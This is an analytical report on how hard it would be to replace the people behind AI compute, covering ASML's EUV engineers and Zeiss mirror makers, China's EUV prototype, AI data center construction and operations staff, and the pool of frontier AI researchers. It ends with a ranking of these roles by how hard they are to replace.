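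ASML says the parts of an EUV machine are so complex and unusual that having several suppliers is often economically impractical. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, according to Low, Turner and Dean's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (2026), but ASML sells only about 50 machines a year. If it cost €2 billion to develop a set of mirrors and the equipment to make them, and ASML sold 500 machines over ten years, a single supplier would have to recover €4 million per machine. If two suppliers each spent that much and split the orders equally, each would have to recover €8 million per machine and would get half as much practice. A second supplier would also need years to reach the required precision, and ASML would be paying for mirrors it couldn't use in the meantime.

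For many parts, ASML follows a principle it calls "single sourcing, dual competence". This presumably means one company makes the part while another keeps the skills to make it. That would shorten the replacement time for simpler parts, but it would be hard to apply to the mirrors.

Zeiss SMT's employees therefore have considerable positional power, and ASML lists strikes among the events that could interrupt its supplies. But their power is mostly over new machines. If the mirror polishers stopped work, the machines already in fabs would keep printing until they needed new optics.

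### What the engineers know

ASML says that engineers with the necessary expertise are scarce and usually can't be found in other industries, so it trains its own. It expects learning to take longer as the machines become more complex. ASML spends heavily on training, which suggests that the shortage is real, even though companies have some reason to exaggerate the risks they disclose to investors in order to avoid lawsuits. At a press conference on its 2025 results, ASML said that an average of 400 employees a day train at one of its centers, on the same machines that customers use. It also opened a training academy in Phoenix in 2025, near TSMC's new fabs.

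About 23,000 of ASML's employees, just over half, have been there for less than five years. The other 21,000 or so have more experience and can teach them. Attrition was 4.1% in 2025, a little higher than at Nvidia or TSMC. When its longtime technology chief, Martin van den Brink, retired in 2024, ASML chose a successor who had worked there for more than 25 years.

ASML has lost knowledge when people retired. Its PAS 5500 machines date from the early 1990s, and nearly all of them are still in use. About ten years ago, the company started a program to keep them running until at least 2035. One difficulty was that the engineers who understood the machines were retiring. ASML has had to recover old documentation and reverse-engineer parts, working out from a finished part how it was designed. The drawings for its EUV machines probably don't record everything its engineers know either.

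### Keeping the machines running

ASML tests most machines in its own factory and then ships them to the customer's fab, where its engineers install them and test them again. It sometimes leaves part of the factory testing until the machine reaches the fab, which speeds up delivery but adds to the work done on site. A new machine normally comes with a one-year warranty, and customers can buy service contracts that cover labor, parts or both.

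ASML sold 145 EUV machines from 2023 to 2025 and has probably sold about 300 in all. With 2,500 to 4,500 support staff, that is roughly eight to 15 people per machine. They work in shifts, so two or three are on duty per machine at any time. Fewer are available for repairs, because some install new machines or help customers adjust their processes.

A minimum crew could be much smaller. With one engineer on duty for every two machines, 300 machines would need about 750 people in shifts, plus specialists for the hardest faults. More than 1,700 of the 2,500 to 4,500 would then have to refuse before routine service failed everywhere, if ASML could move the others wherever they were needed. It might not be able to, because the machines are in several countries and a service engineer in Arizona can't quickly take over a shift in Taiwan. If a local team refused, it could therefore disrupt service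 more than its size suggests.

Customers also have their own technicians, and ASML warns investors that customers might do more of the servicing themselves or hire other companies to do it. This is easier with older machines. Fab engineers who are new to the industry typically need one to two years of training, and an EUV service engineer probably needs at least that much.

ASML's spare parts are harder to replace than its labor. Tin gradually dirties the collector mirror, and the droplet generator wears out. A machine in good condition would probably run for days or weeks without ASML's help, and perhaps for some months if the fab had spare parts and skilled technicians, though its output would fall as the mirror got dirtier. ASML reuses 90% of the parts returned from customers and its own factories, so the supply of spares depends on its repair centers as well as on the factories that make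 new parts.

### The 1,700 jobs

In January 2026, ASML announced plans to cut about 1,700 positions, even though its sales rose 16% in 2025. The cuts mainly affect leadership roles in its technology and IT organizations. Evertiq (2026) reported that ASML would assign most engineers to a specific product or module and create new engineering jobs. The 1,700 figure is net of those new jobs. The company expected manufacturing, customer support and sales to keep growing, and in its results release ASML (2026) said it was still investing in people.

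The company was not short of money, so this suggests that it thinks it can do without some managers but not without the engineers who design the machines or the people who build and service them. Engineers had told the company that slow procedures kept them from engineering, so it may even expect to develop machines faster with fewer managers.

The cut amounts to 3.9% of the workforce, slightly less than the share of employees who leave in an ordinary year. It doesn't show how many people ASML could lose at once. A company that chooses which jobs to cut can keep the people who know the most and give those leaving time to hand over their work, whereas a mass refusal could include the people who know the most.

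### China's attempt to do without ASML

China has the strongest reason to replace this workforce. Under US pressure, the Netherlands has blocked sales of EUV machines to China, and ASML has never sold one there. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. It fills almost an entire factory floor, while ASML's most advanced machines are about the size of a school bus. The prototype had produced EUV light but not a working chip. Reuters relied mainly on two unnamed people who knew the project.

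Former ASML engineers built the prototype, and the two people thought it would have been nearly impossible without them. Many were born in China and had recently retired. They worked under false names, and some recognized former colleagues who were doing the same. China's campaign to recruit chip experts from abroad, which started in 2019, offered signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000. Signing bonuses for a hundred experts would total at most $70 million, less than a third of the price of one EUV machine.

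About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines, and receive a bonus when they succeed. A camera over each desk records their work, presumably to capture some of their tacit knowledge. The project also salvages parts from older ASML machines and buys others through intermediaries. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, coordinates the wider effort, which involves thousands of engineers at companies and research institutes.

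ASML could do little to prevent the recruitment. European privacy law limits how closely the company can follow former employees, and ASML has found confidentiality agreements difficult to enforce abroad. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer, who declared bankruptcy and continued to work in Beijing. ASML restricts EUV knowledge to selected employees, so a recruiter should need several people to cover the whole machine. But at its present attrition rate about 1,800 people leave the company each year, so many people who know something about its machines no longer work there.

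The mirrors have been the hardest part to copy. An institute in Changchun got the prototype's optics working in early 2025, but they still needed a lot of improvement, and the project has struggled to obtain anything like Zeiss's mirrors. This may be partly because the veterans Reuters described came from ASML rather than Zeiss. Chinese companies have a similar problem with older technology. According to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that China's flagship DUV machine uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML.

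More news followed in 2026:

- In July, Reuters reported that China had started producing immersion DUV machines, the most advanced DUV type, but that its EUV machine was still years from production.
- In August, James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, put Chinese DUV production at five machines a year, against 130 at ASML. The EUV prototype had still made no chips.
- On October 9, a senior Huawei executive, Richard Yu, confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).
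- A week later, Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, described a prototype light source from the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex. The company says 90% of its parts are Chinese, but mass production is three to five years away.

ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source in April 2025, 67 times as powerful as Langdao Silex's. The light source is also only one part of the problem. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects such announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States that its export controls are pointless. Another South Korean professor pointed out that state-funded projects need results to show. These are reasons to discount the publicity, but they don't apply to the secret prototype, which nobody had announced.

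Forecasts differ widely, partly because they are about different achievements:

| Who | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| China's government, according to Reuters' sources | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project | The same | 2030 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis | EUV machines not yet ready for commercial use | 2030 |
| Low and colleagues | Large-scale commercial chip production | Late 2030s |
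| Experts cited by Jo | A viable machine | Not within a decade |

Low and colleagues based their forecast on ASML's history. ASML completed a prototype in 2001 and shipped its first EUV machines in 2006, and the technology entered commercial chip production in 2019. If China's prototype is comparable to the 2006 machines and progress takes the same 13 years, China would reach commercial production in 2038. If it is closer to the 2001 prototype, the date would be 2043. One company's history is weak evidence, and China has the advantage of knowing that the technology works and roughly how. But it lacks suppliers as experienced as ASML's. The late 2030s therefore seem a reasonable estimate for commercial production, though China could make a few working chips much earlier.

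Replacing only ASML's staff would probably take less time than China's experience suggests. A new workforce in Veldhoven would start with ASML's drawings, its factories and above all its suppliers, which the Chinese engineers lack. But the Chinese engineers have had help from ASML veterans, while a new workforce might have none if everyone with experience refused to teach. With the suppliers still working and a few hundred veterans willing to help, ASML could probably rebuild its staff in several years. If the mirror makers at Zeiss refused as well, it could take much longer, because China's state-funded project has yet to match their work even with thousands of engineers.

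## How many people build and operate AI data centers?

Accelerators need a data center with enough power and cooling. Thousands of people build a large AI site over about two years, and a few hundred then run it. Companies often announce both numbers together and do not always say which workers they count.

### Abilene and Memphis

The first of OpenAI's Stargate data centers is in Abilene, Texas. The developer Crusoe started building it in June 2024 and planned eight buildings with a total capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, according to Data Center Dynamics. In a September fact sheet, Oracle (2025), OpenAI's partner at the site, put the construction crew at more than 6,400 workers a day. Two months later, Crusoe put it at 7,000, according to w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*. Most large data centers have only 1,500 to 3,000 workers at the peak of construction, according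 to ThinkSet, a consultancy's magazine.

Estimates of the permanent jobs are much further apart. Advisor Perspectives reported in January 2025 that the developers had guaranteed only 57, though Crusoe expected more than 100. Crusoe was working on only the first two buildings at the time, so these figures probably don't cover the whole site. A later agreement offers Crusoe an 85% cut in property tax and requires 357 jobs that pay at least $57,600 a year, according to Business Insider's *Crusoe's Project Stargate data center tax break in Abilene, Texas* (2025). The developers have promised either 357 or 414 jobs, depending on whether the 357 include the earlier 57. Both totals are close to the 400 in the Development Corporation of Abilene's *Project Radiance* (2025). A more recent estimate from Construction Owners is about 300.

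Oracle's fact sheet gives a much higher figure, nearly 1,700, but this includes a nearby expansion. OpenAI has since pulled out of the expansion, and Microsoft has acquired it, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*.

Elon Musk's company xAI built a data center called Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. The head of the local chamber of commerce expected about 320 permanent jobs in its first phase, according to WREG, a local television station. The chamber later promised 500. But in January 2026, Oligarch Watch's *Imported talent, local pollution*, which is highly critical of the project, found only 99 people online who seemed to work there. The true number is probably higher, since many technicians have no online profile.

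| Site | Power | Permanent jobs | Jobs per 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, without the expansion | 1,200 MW | 300–414 | 25–35 |
| Abilene, with the expansion | About 1,900 MW | Nearly 1,700 | About 90 |
| Colossus 1 | 300 MW from the grid | 99–320 | 33–107 |
| Oracle's sites in four states | More than 5,000 MW | Nearly 8,000 | Up to 160 |

The last row combines two sources. *Oracle AI Data Centers to Create 8,000 Jobs Across Four US States* (Coleman, 2026) gives Oracle's forecast of permanent jobs. *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the capacity figure, which may not cover exactly the same sites.

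The companies' incentives may explain some of the differences. A developer that could lose a tax break for missing its jobs target has a reason to promise few jobs, while a company that wants local support for a new site may count as many as it can, perhaps including contractors and office staff.

### A shift roster for Abilene

Electrical technicians at a data center maintain the transformers, switchgear, batteries and backup generators. Cooling technicians look after the chillers, pumps and pipes. Hardware technicians replace failed servers and cables, and network engineers maintain the connections between servers. Guards control who comes in. Operators in a control room watch for alarms, and some companies have remote operators who cover many sites and can restart servers. The engineers who manage a training run usually work elsewhere.

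Covering one post around the clock takes about five people, as at the glassworks. Most operators schedule shifts of eight to ten hours, according to Uptime Institute's *Staffing crisis persists as colos struggle to retain junior operators* (2025). Twelve-hour shifts would reduce handovers but require the same number of people if everyone still worked 40 hours a week.

The number of hardware technicians depends on how often equipment fails. OpenAI expected 5 GW to run about two million chips, which implies 480,000 at Abilene. At the rate in Meta's newer log, 0.29 interruptions a day per thousand chips, the site would have about 140 a day. If each took two hours of a technician's time, 12 technicians would have to be on duty at any moment. The other numbers in this roster are assumptions:

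| Job | On duty at any time | Employees needed |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical technicians, one per building | 8 | 40 |
| Cooling technicians, one per building | 8 | 40 |
| Hardware technicians | 12 | 60 |
| Control room and on-site gas plant | 4 | 20 |
| Network engineers | 2 | 10 |
| Security guards | 8 | 40 |
| Managers, planners and others on day shifts | – | 60 |
| Total | 42 | 270 |

The total is slightly below the 300 to 414 jobs that local sources give, so those figures seem about right. Oracle's figures are harder to explain unless they include many people who don't operate the site.

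A crew that only kept the power and cooling running for a year, and did not repair broken servers, could be much smaller. With one electrical and one cooling technician for every two buildings, plus staff for the control room and gas plant, it would need 60 people to fill 12 posts. The site has 100 people in those jobs, so 41 would have to refuse to work before the crew fell short, or more if the operator could bring in contractors.

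OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 and Anthropic's at about 1.4 GW. At 25 to 100 people per 100 MW, OpenAI's capacity takes 475 to 1,900 people and Anthropic's takes 350 to 1,400. Most of these people work for other companies, and some work for competitors. For example, Anthropic has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from xAI.

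Epoch AI cites forecasts that each company will have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. Operating that capacity would take 2,500 to 12,000 staff across the two companies. Building the extra capacity takes far more people. If Abilene's crew averaged half its peak over two years, the site took about 7,000 worker-years, or 5,800 per gigawatt. At that rate, adding 6.7 to 8.7 GW would take about 39,000 to 51,000 worker-years. This is only a rough guide to the number of builders in 2026, because some of the work took place before 2026 and some of the capacity is in existing buildings.

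### Staff shortages and human error

Uptime Institute, which certifies and advises data centers, runs the main surveys of their staff. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that 53% of 607 operators had difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46% of 650 the year before. Of 572 operators, 38% reported a skills gap in electrical work, 13 percentage points more than in 2023, and the same share reported one in junior operations staff.

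Some of this shortage comes from companies in the industry hiring one another's staff. Competitors had hired staff away from 28% of operators, and employers outside the industry from 10%. The surveys also cover mostly ordinary data centers. Only 24% of operators had any racks (cabinets of servers) that draw 30 kilowatts or more, while racks at AI sites can draw over 100.

A widely repeated estimate that the data center industry is short of about 2.4 million workers is too high to believe. Equinix's *The Heartbeat of the Digital World Runs on People* (2026) attributes the estimate to Uptime Institute. Even at 100 people per 100 MW, that many workers could run 2,400 GW, many times the capacity of all the world's data centers. The figure may instead be an estimate of the total number of workers the industry needs.

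People also cause outages. In Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026*, 92% of 220 respondents said human error had contributed at least slightly to their significant outages over the past three years, but only about three in ten called it a major contributor. When asked how people had contributed, 59% of 199 respondents said staff had failed to follow procedures. At most a quarter blamed a lack of staff.

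One such mistake disrupted financial markets in 2025. Someone made a procedural error during cooling system maintenance at a CyrusOne data center used by the exchange company CME. A chiller failed, and the resulting outage lasted 11 hours.

A company that quickly replaced experienced technicians would therefore probably have more outages, even if it filled every post. Outages have nevertheless become less common despite the present shortage. In 2026, 47% of 715 operators reported one in the past three years, compared with 74% in 2020. Donnellan and colleagues attribute the decline to years of investment in backup equipment, monitoring and better procedures.

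### Electricians

Building a data center takes a lot of electrical work, and electricians were scarce in the United States in 2026. The Associated General Contractors of America (AGC), a trade association, surveyed 1,830 people at construction firms in July and August. According to AGC's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026), 81% of firms with openings for electricians had trouble filling them, the highest share for any craft. Of the firms that reported on the effects of data center projects, 58% said the projects had increased competition for skilled workers.

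Another trade association, ABC, estimated that construction needed 349,000 additional workers in 2026. That estimate covers all US construction, and most of those workers would replace retirees, according to *高薪抢工，美国数据中心建设告急* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 金融时报. About a fifth of US electricians are over 55. Both associations want more public support for training, so they have some reason to stress the shortage. AGC's survey also found that 37% of firms had cut their staff by at least 5% over the past year, so some workers must be available.

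The shortage is much worse near a large site. Texas has about 71,000 electricians, according to TechSpot. If a third of the 7,000 people at Abilene were electricians, that one project employed about 3% of the state's electricians in a city of 126,000 people. According to 凤凰网's *一天挖走42名电工、开出三倍高薪* (2026), Scotty Wristen, a local electrician, said that data centers paid at least three times what he could. He also said, second-hand, that another firm had lost 42 people in one day. Tom's Hardware's *Exploding number of AI data center build-outs delay Texas housing projects* gives a smaller pay difference of 75%, plus overtime and bonuses.

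Wristen has responded by training beginners. He told The Texas Tribune (2026) that each one usually means "four or five months of hell" because beginners make small, costly mistakes. A license takes years of apprenticeship, so Texas has simplified license transfers for electricians who qualified in Alabama, Arkansas or Iowa. Meta plans to spend $115 million on training skilled workers this year, and Google has committed $50 million.

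The clearest delays so far are in home building. Houses in Texas take two months longer to complete, according to Tom's Hardware. Worker shortages had delayed projects at 42% of the firms in AGC's survey, but the survey covers every kind of construction. PwC's *The real risk to the AI economy* says some technology companies have postponed large data centers by years, but it does not separate worker shortages from other causes, such as a lack of power. Data center builders have made the worker shortage worse, but it probably affects them less than home builders because they can outbid home builders for workers.

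### Power companies and equipment makers

An AI site also depends on people who don't work there. According to Fortune (2025), Memphis's utility had to arrange a new substation, at xAI's expense, to supply the first 150 MW. The law also required the utility's staff to study xAI's request for another 150 MW. xAI used temporary generators while it waited.

xAI relied on its own gas turbines and batteries for its second Memphis site, Colossus 2. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* lists about 1,300 MW of generating capacity there and no grid power. xAI put the turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. This made the site less dependent on the utility's employees but more dependent on the people who make and maintain turbines and supply gas. Abilene has a 360.5 MW gas plant as backup, with half the turbines from GE Vernova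 and half from Solar Turbines, according to Lockwood, who keeps notes on large computing sites.

The numbers of people in these groups are rough estimates:

| Outside group | When the site needs them | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Grid controllers | All the time, if the site uses the grid | 50–100 per control room |
| Gas pipeline controllers | All the time, if the site burns gas | 25–50 per control room |
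| Line and substation crews | After a fault, and for new connections | Hundreds per region |
| Turbine and transformer makers | For new sites, overhauls and spare parts | Tens of thousands worldwide |
| Makers of servers and cooling equipment | For new sites, difficult faults and spare parts | Tens of thousands worldwide |

The few controllers also keep homes and hospitals supplied, so they could not easily withhold their work from the data center alone unless they deliberately disconnected it. Equipment makers could more easily single out AI companies by holding back deliveries, but this would affect new sites long before existing ones. In Uptime Institute's 2025 staffing survey, 42% of 318 respondents named manufacturers' delivery times among their greatest challenges, while 37% named hiring.

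### Common and specialized skills

Most people who build and run AI data centers have skills that other industries also use. An electrician who has worked in a hospital or factory already knows about switchgear and backup power. Cooling technicians can come from large office buildings, and turbine operators from power plants. Kelly Services, a staffing company, advises data center employers to recruit from telecommunications and utility grid operations (Kalser, 2026, *Data center employers face acute shortage of skilled workers, report finds*).

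Some of the work is specific to AI sites. Technicians must maintain pipes that carry liquid to the chips inside the servers, where a leak can destroy expensive equipment. A rack that draws 100 kilowatts uses about as much power as 80 American homes and can overheat very quickly if the flow stops. Thousands of chips in a training run may start and stop working at the same time, which causes swings in power demand that electrical staff at an ordinary data center seldom see. Hardware technicians and network engineers must know the particular servers and connections well enough to find a fault among hundreds of thousands of chips.

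But much of this equipment is standardized. xAI built Colossus from identical liquid-cooled racks, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*, so a technician who learns to repair one can repair thousands of others. Someone with experience in an ordinary data center could probably learn the routine work in a few months.

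## Which roles are hardest to replace, and how deep is the talent pool?

Data center operators can recruit from many other industries, but AI companies have far fewer sources of people who can lead a training run. About a hundred people or many tens of thousands could be able to do frontier AI research, depending on what "able" means.

### From a hundred people to tens of thousands

The narrowest definition of the talent pool includes only people who have led a large training run. OpenAI named seven leaders and 21 foundational contributors for o1. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) reports that DeepSeek called 18 of the 194 contributors to R1, its first well-known reasoning model, "core". If 10 to 15 developers each have seven to 20 such people, the pool is 70 to 300. The anonymous technologist's guess of about 100, which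 Brookings relayed, is within that range.

A wider definition includes everyone who has worked on a frontier model. In August 2026, the British company Zeki Data counted 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Zeki used public information, so it probably missed some people, and it left out managers and executives. But it also counted many who work on robotics, computer vision or science. If a quarter to half of those counted have worked on a frontier model, the pool is about 5,000 to 10,000. Author lists give a similar estimate. If ten to 15 developers each had as many researchers and engineers as DeepSeek credits for V4.1-Flash, the total would be about 4,700 to 7,000.

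It is much harder to estimate how many people could learn the work within a year, given experienced colleagues and a cluster to practice on. Zeki Data's *US Sets Off Major Global Shift of Top AI Talent* (2025) describes a group of 800,000 people as the top talent in AI. If 5% to 10% of them could learn the work, that would be 40,000 to 80,000 people, but the percentage is a guess.

| Definition | Estimated pool | Weakest assumption |
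|---|---|---|
| Has led a large run | 70–300 | The number of leaders at each developer |
| Has worked on a frontier model | 5,000–10,000 | The share of research staff who have done so |
| Could learn within a year | 40,000–80,000 | The share of AI specialists who are good enough |

Recent hiring is some evidence that the last group is large. According to Zeki, research and engineering staff have grown by about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic since 2022. The companies can't have hired only people who had already trained such models, because few people had done so by 2022.

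Building a new frontier model takes roughly 70 to 130 people, so the pool of people with experience is about 40 to 140 times the size of one team. But nearly all of them already work for an AI company, and a company that lost its staff would have to outbid its rivals for replacements. National borders also limit whom it can hire. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. China produces more graduates in relevant subjects than the United States at both bachelor's and doctoral level, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025).

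### DeepSeek's authors

DeepSeek is the best-documented case of a team that reached the frontier from outside the leading companies. Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex, a public research catalog, to look up the publications and employers of all 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. They found affiliations for 201 people, 111 of whom had never had one outside China. The Hoover Institution published that study and a June 2026 update, which covers seven papers and 356 authors. In the update, 145 of the 271 authors with known affiliations (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, almost the same share as in the first study.

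One study found a core of 31 people who had worked on all of DeepSeek's first five papers, and another found 31 who had worked on all seven. Anyone on all seven must have been on the first five, so apparently nobody dropped out of the core. But the studies used slightly different rules for inclusion, and DeepSeek also credits people who have left.

The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations, not far below the median of 338 for the 265 people credited on OpenAI's o1 system card. Zegart and Johnston therefore disagree with press descriptions of DeepSeek's staff as young and untested. Both medians are modest, so the typical contributor at either company was evidently a capable researcher rather than an academic star. This suggests that many other people could do the same work.

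OpenAlex probably confuses some of these authors with other people of the same name. It lists some of them at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, which are unlikely affiliations for people who build language models. Such errors would exaggerate the authors' foreign ties, so the share who trained entirely in China may be higher than 53.5%.

DeepSeek started in 2023 and released R1 in January 2025, so it took about two years to build a team that could compete with the best American companies. DeepSeek could learn from its rivals' published research, but a replacement team at OpenAI or Anthropic could too.

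### What happened to the companies that lost people

In the summer of 2025, Meta hired researchers from several rivals for a new superintelligence group. *Meta drained OpenAI in 2025*, Keenable's machine-compiled list of public moves, includes 12 people who went from OpenAI to Meta that year. Among them were Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta made the group's chief scientist, and three people from OpenAI's Zurich office. Such lists are incomplete. This one has 27 moves between the leading companies since the start of 2025, while two others from Keenable, *The AI talent war* and *57 researchers changed frontier labs since 2025*, have 46 and 57 for nearly the same period.

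OpenAI lost its lead for a while. According to the SemiAnalysis newsletter *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro was arguably the best model in the world by November 2025 and had prompted a "code red" at OpenAI. Kan and colleagues mention pretraining problems that OpenAI later overcame. The departures may have made these problems worse, but a year later OpenAI had the second-best model on the index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models. Meta gained less than it probably hoped, and at the end of 2025 Kan and colleagues still counted only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as leaders.

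OpenAI lost many more people than the lists show. According to Zeki, it hired 5.7 researchers and engineers in 2025 for each one who left. If its research staff grew that year at the average rate of 97%, then for every 100 people it had at the start, about 21 left and about 118 joined. OpenAI therefore seems to have replaced a fifth of its researchers in a year while remaining among the leading labs.

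Google DeepMind's losses in 2026 were more senior:

| Who left | Known for | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| David Silver | AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go | Ineffable Intelligence, his own company |
| Noam Shazeer | Co-leading Gemini | OpenAI |
| John Jumper, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | Anthropic |
| Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le | Dean was Google's chief scientist, and Vinyals co-led Gemini | Discovery Loop, their own company |

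On the day Dean's departure became public, Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had been there for 13 years, according to Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Current and former staff told Nolan that people were leaving because of rivals' cash offers, low morale and the chance to own stock in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Several Google employees also said publicly that they had resigned over an April deal that lets the US military use the company's technology, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

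DeepMind was still hiring about two researchers and engineers for each one it lost, down from 12 in 2023. Its number of specialists in language models and multimodal systems probably grew, although it lost experience. Nolan reports a net loss in these fields because 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of joiners specialized in them. With two joiners for every leaver, however, those percentages mean that about 31 specialists joined for every 19 who left.

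Kan and colleagues wrote in August that Google's chances of having the best model again had "dropped to zero". They blamed its slow, timid culture and its decision to sell so many of its chips to Anthropic more than the loss of Dean or Shazeer. Google then released Gemini 4 Carbon, and in November the slightly stronger Gemini 4 Neon, which put it back among the leading developers. The forecast already looks badly wrong. However, Gemini 4 is an imperfect test because Google was already working on it before Dean and his colleagues left.

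The new companies have shown that senior researchers can raise money quickly. Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in its first round. But none has yet produced a leading general-purpose model, and some don't intend to. Discovery Loop, for example, aims to automate research. It still depends on its founders' old employer, since Alphabet, Google's parent company, has invested in it and will supply its computing power, according to Fortune (2026). Former OpenAI executives founded Thinking Machines, which lost three co-founders to OpenAI in January 2026. It was still releasing models in November, though its newest was small.

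### When a colleague dies

People often leave a company that is already in trouble, so these cases can't show how much the departures mattered. Unexpected deaths are better evidence because they have little to do with how well the company is doing.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research. On average, they were 57 and had 47 coauthors at US medical schools. The study matched each coauthor with a similar scientist whose eminent collaborator had not died, and compared how the two groups' output changed. After the deaths, the coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover.

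Close and recent collaborators lost only slightly more output than other coauthors, and the difference was not statistically significant. Coauthors who worked on similar topics lost considerably more. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that losing the star's ideas hurt coauthors more than losing any particular skill. The combined loss across 47 coauthors equaled the total output of two to four average coauthors, in addition to the loss of the star's own work.

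*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that after a star scientist died, collaborators published less in the star's field, while other scientists published much more (8.6% more, according to the working paper). The other scientists' new articles were especially likely to be highly cited, and many came from people new to the field. Losing a leading researcher could therefore set back an AI company without slowing the industry much. The company might even benefit if the person had been blocking other approaches. But AI researchers can't take up a new topic as easily as university scientists can, because they need an employer's chips.

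The best evidence on ordinary workers comes from Germany. *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) compared about 34,000 small firms where a worker had died unexpectedly with similar firms where nobody had. The remaining workers' earnings rose by about 0.6% in the year after the death, and they became more likely to stay. Their pay would not have changed if firms could easily hire a substitute. The gains went mainly to people in the same occupation as the worker who died. When a manager or specialist died, wages in other occupations fell, presumably because those workers were less productive without them.

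Jäger and colleagues use an economic model to estimate that replacing a worker costs 65% to 278% of a year's salary. Surveys of employers usually find a cost of about one month's pay. The cost was higher when few people outside the firm had the same skill and when the firm hired more people at once.

Those firms had fewer than 30 employees, and the average worker earned about €27,000, so the percentages may not apply to AI companies. If they did, replacing a researcher on $5 million a year would cost up to $13.9 million. Anthropic took in that much revenue every four hours in the first half of 2026. Replacing a hundred such researchers at once would cost more than a hundred times as much, but probably wouldn't ruin the company.

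Both kinds of study measure the effect of losing one person whose colleagues stayed, so they can't show what happens when a whole team leaves and nobody remains to teach the newcomers.

### What high pay measures

The high pay of leading AI researchers shows that they are scarce, but a company may pay someone that much without depending on them. Suppose a company spends $20 billion a year on computing power, and one researcher finds a way to use it 0.5% more efficiently, which is worth $100 million a year. The company could sensibly pay that researcher tens of millions, even though its models would keep running and improving if the researcher left.

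A company may also make someone a high offer for what they know about a competitor. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepMind has held some researchers to non-compete agreements of six to 12 months. If DeepMind thinks a year is long enough, it probably expects much of what these researchers know to be out of date by then.

Money doesn't reliably keep people either. In 2024, Google spent $2.7 billion on a deal with Shazeer's startup, Character.AI, partly to bring him back to work on Gemini (Сизов, 2026, *Дослідники штучного інтелекту продовжують залишати Google*). He left again less than two years later.

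The stock market is an even worse measure. Alphabet lost about 6% of its value, more than $245 billion, in one day after Jumper announced he was leaving, according to The Next Web (2026). Jumper is best known for his work on proteins, so investors were probably reacting to what his departure implied about Google.

Workers with low pay can also be very hard to replace. Pay rises when several employers compete for a skill, but a mirror polisher at Zeiss SMT has almost nowhere else to use theirs. Jäger and colleagues point out that replacement costs can let employers pay people less than their work is worth. Even the signing bonuses China used to recruit former ASML engineers were far smaller than a leading AI researcher's yearly pay.

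### Ranking the roles

China's efforts allow a rough comparison of the stages, because Chinese organizations have tried to do all of this work largely without foreign workers. DeepSeek is only months behind the frontier, and Huawei sells its own accelerators. SMIC has had more trouble catching up with TSMC, and the EUV project is even further behind, especially on mirrors.

The ranking below orders roles by how long they would take to replace if everyone in them left but the buildings, equipment and documents remained. Pool sizes come from the estimates for each stage, except those for mirror makers and chip architects, which are guesses. Most training times are also rough judgments.

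| Rank | Role | Pool | Training time | Main employers | Tacit knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EUV mirror makers | A few thousand at most | Several years | Zeiss SMT | Very high |
| 2 | EUV machine developers | 6,400–9,600 | Several years | ASML | Very high |
| 3 | Engineers for advanced chipmaking | 19,000–33,000 at TSMC | 1–2 years, longer for senior roles | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | High |
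| 4 | Lead architects of accelerators | 100–300 | One or two chip generations | About ten companies | High |
| 5 | Leaders of frontier training runs | 70–300 | 2–4 years | 10–15 developers | High, but soon out of date |
| 6 | EUV service engineers | 2,500–4,500 | At least 1–2 years | ASML | Moderate |
| 7 | CUDA maintainers | 1,550–4,650 | About a year | Nvidia | Moderate |
| 8 | Other frontier researchers and engineers | 5,000–10,000 | Up to a year | 10–15 developers | Moderate |
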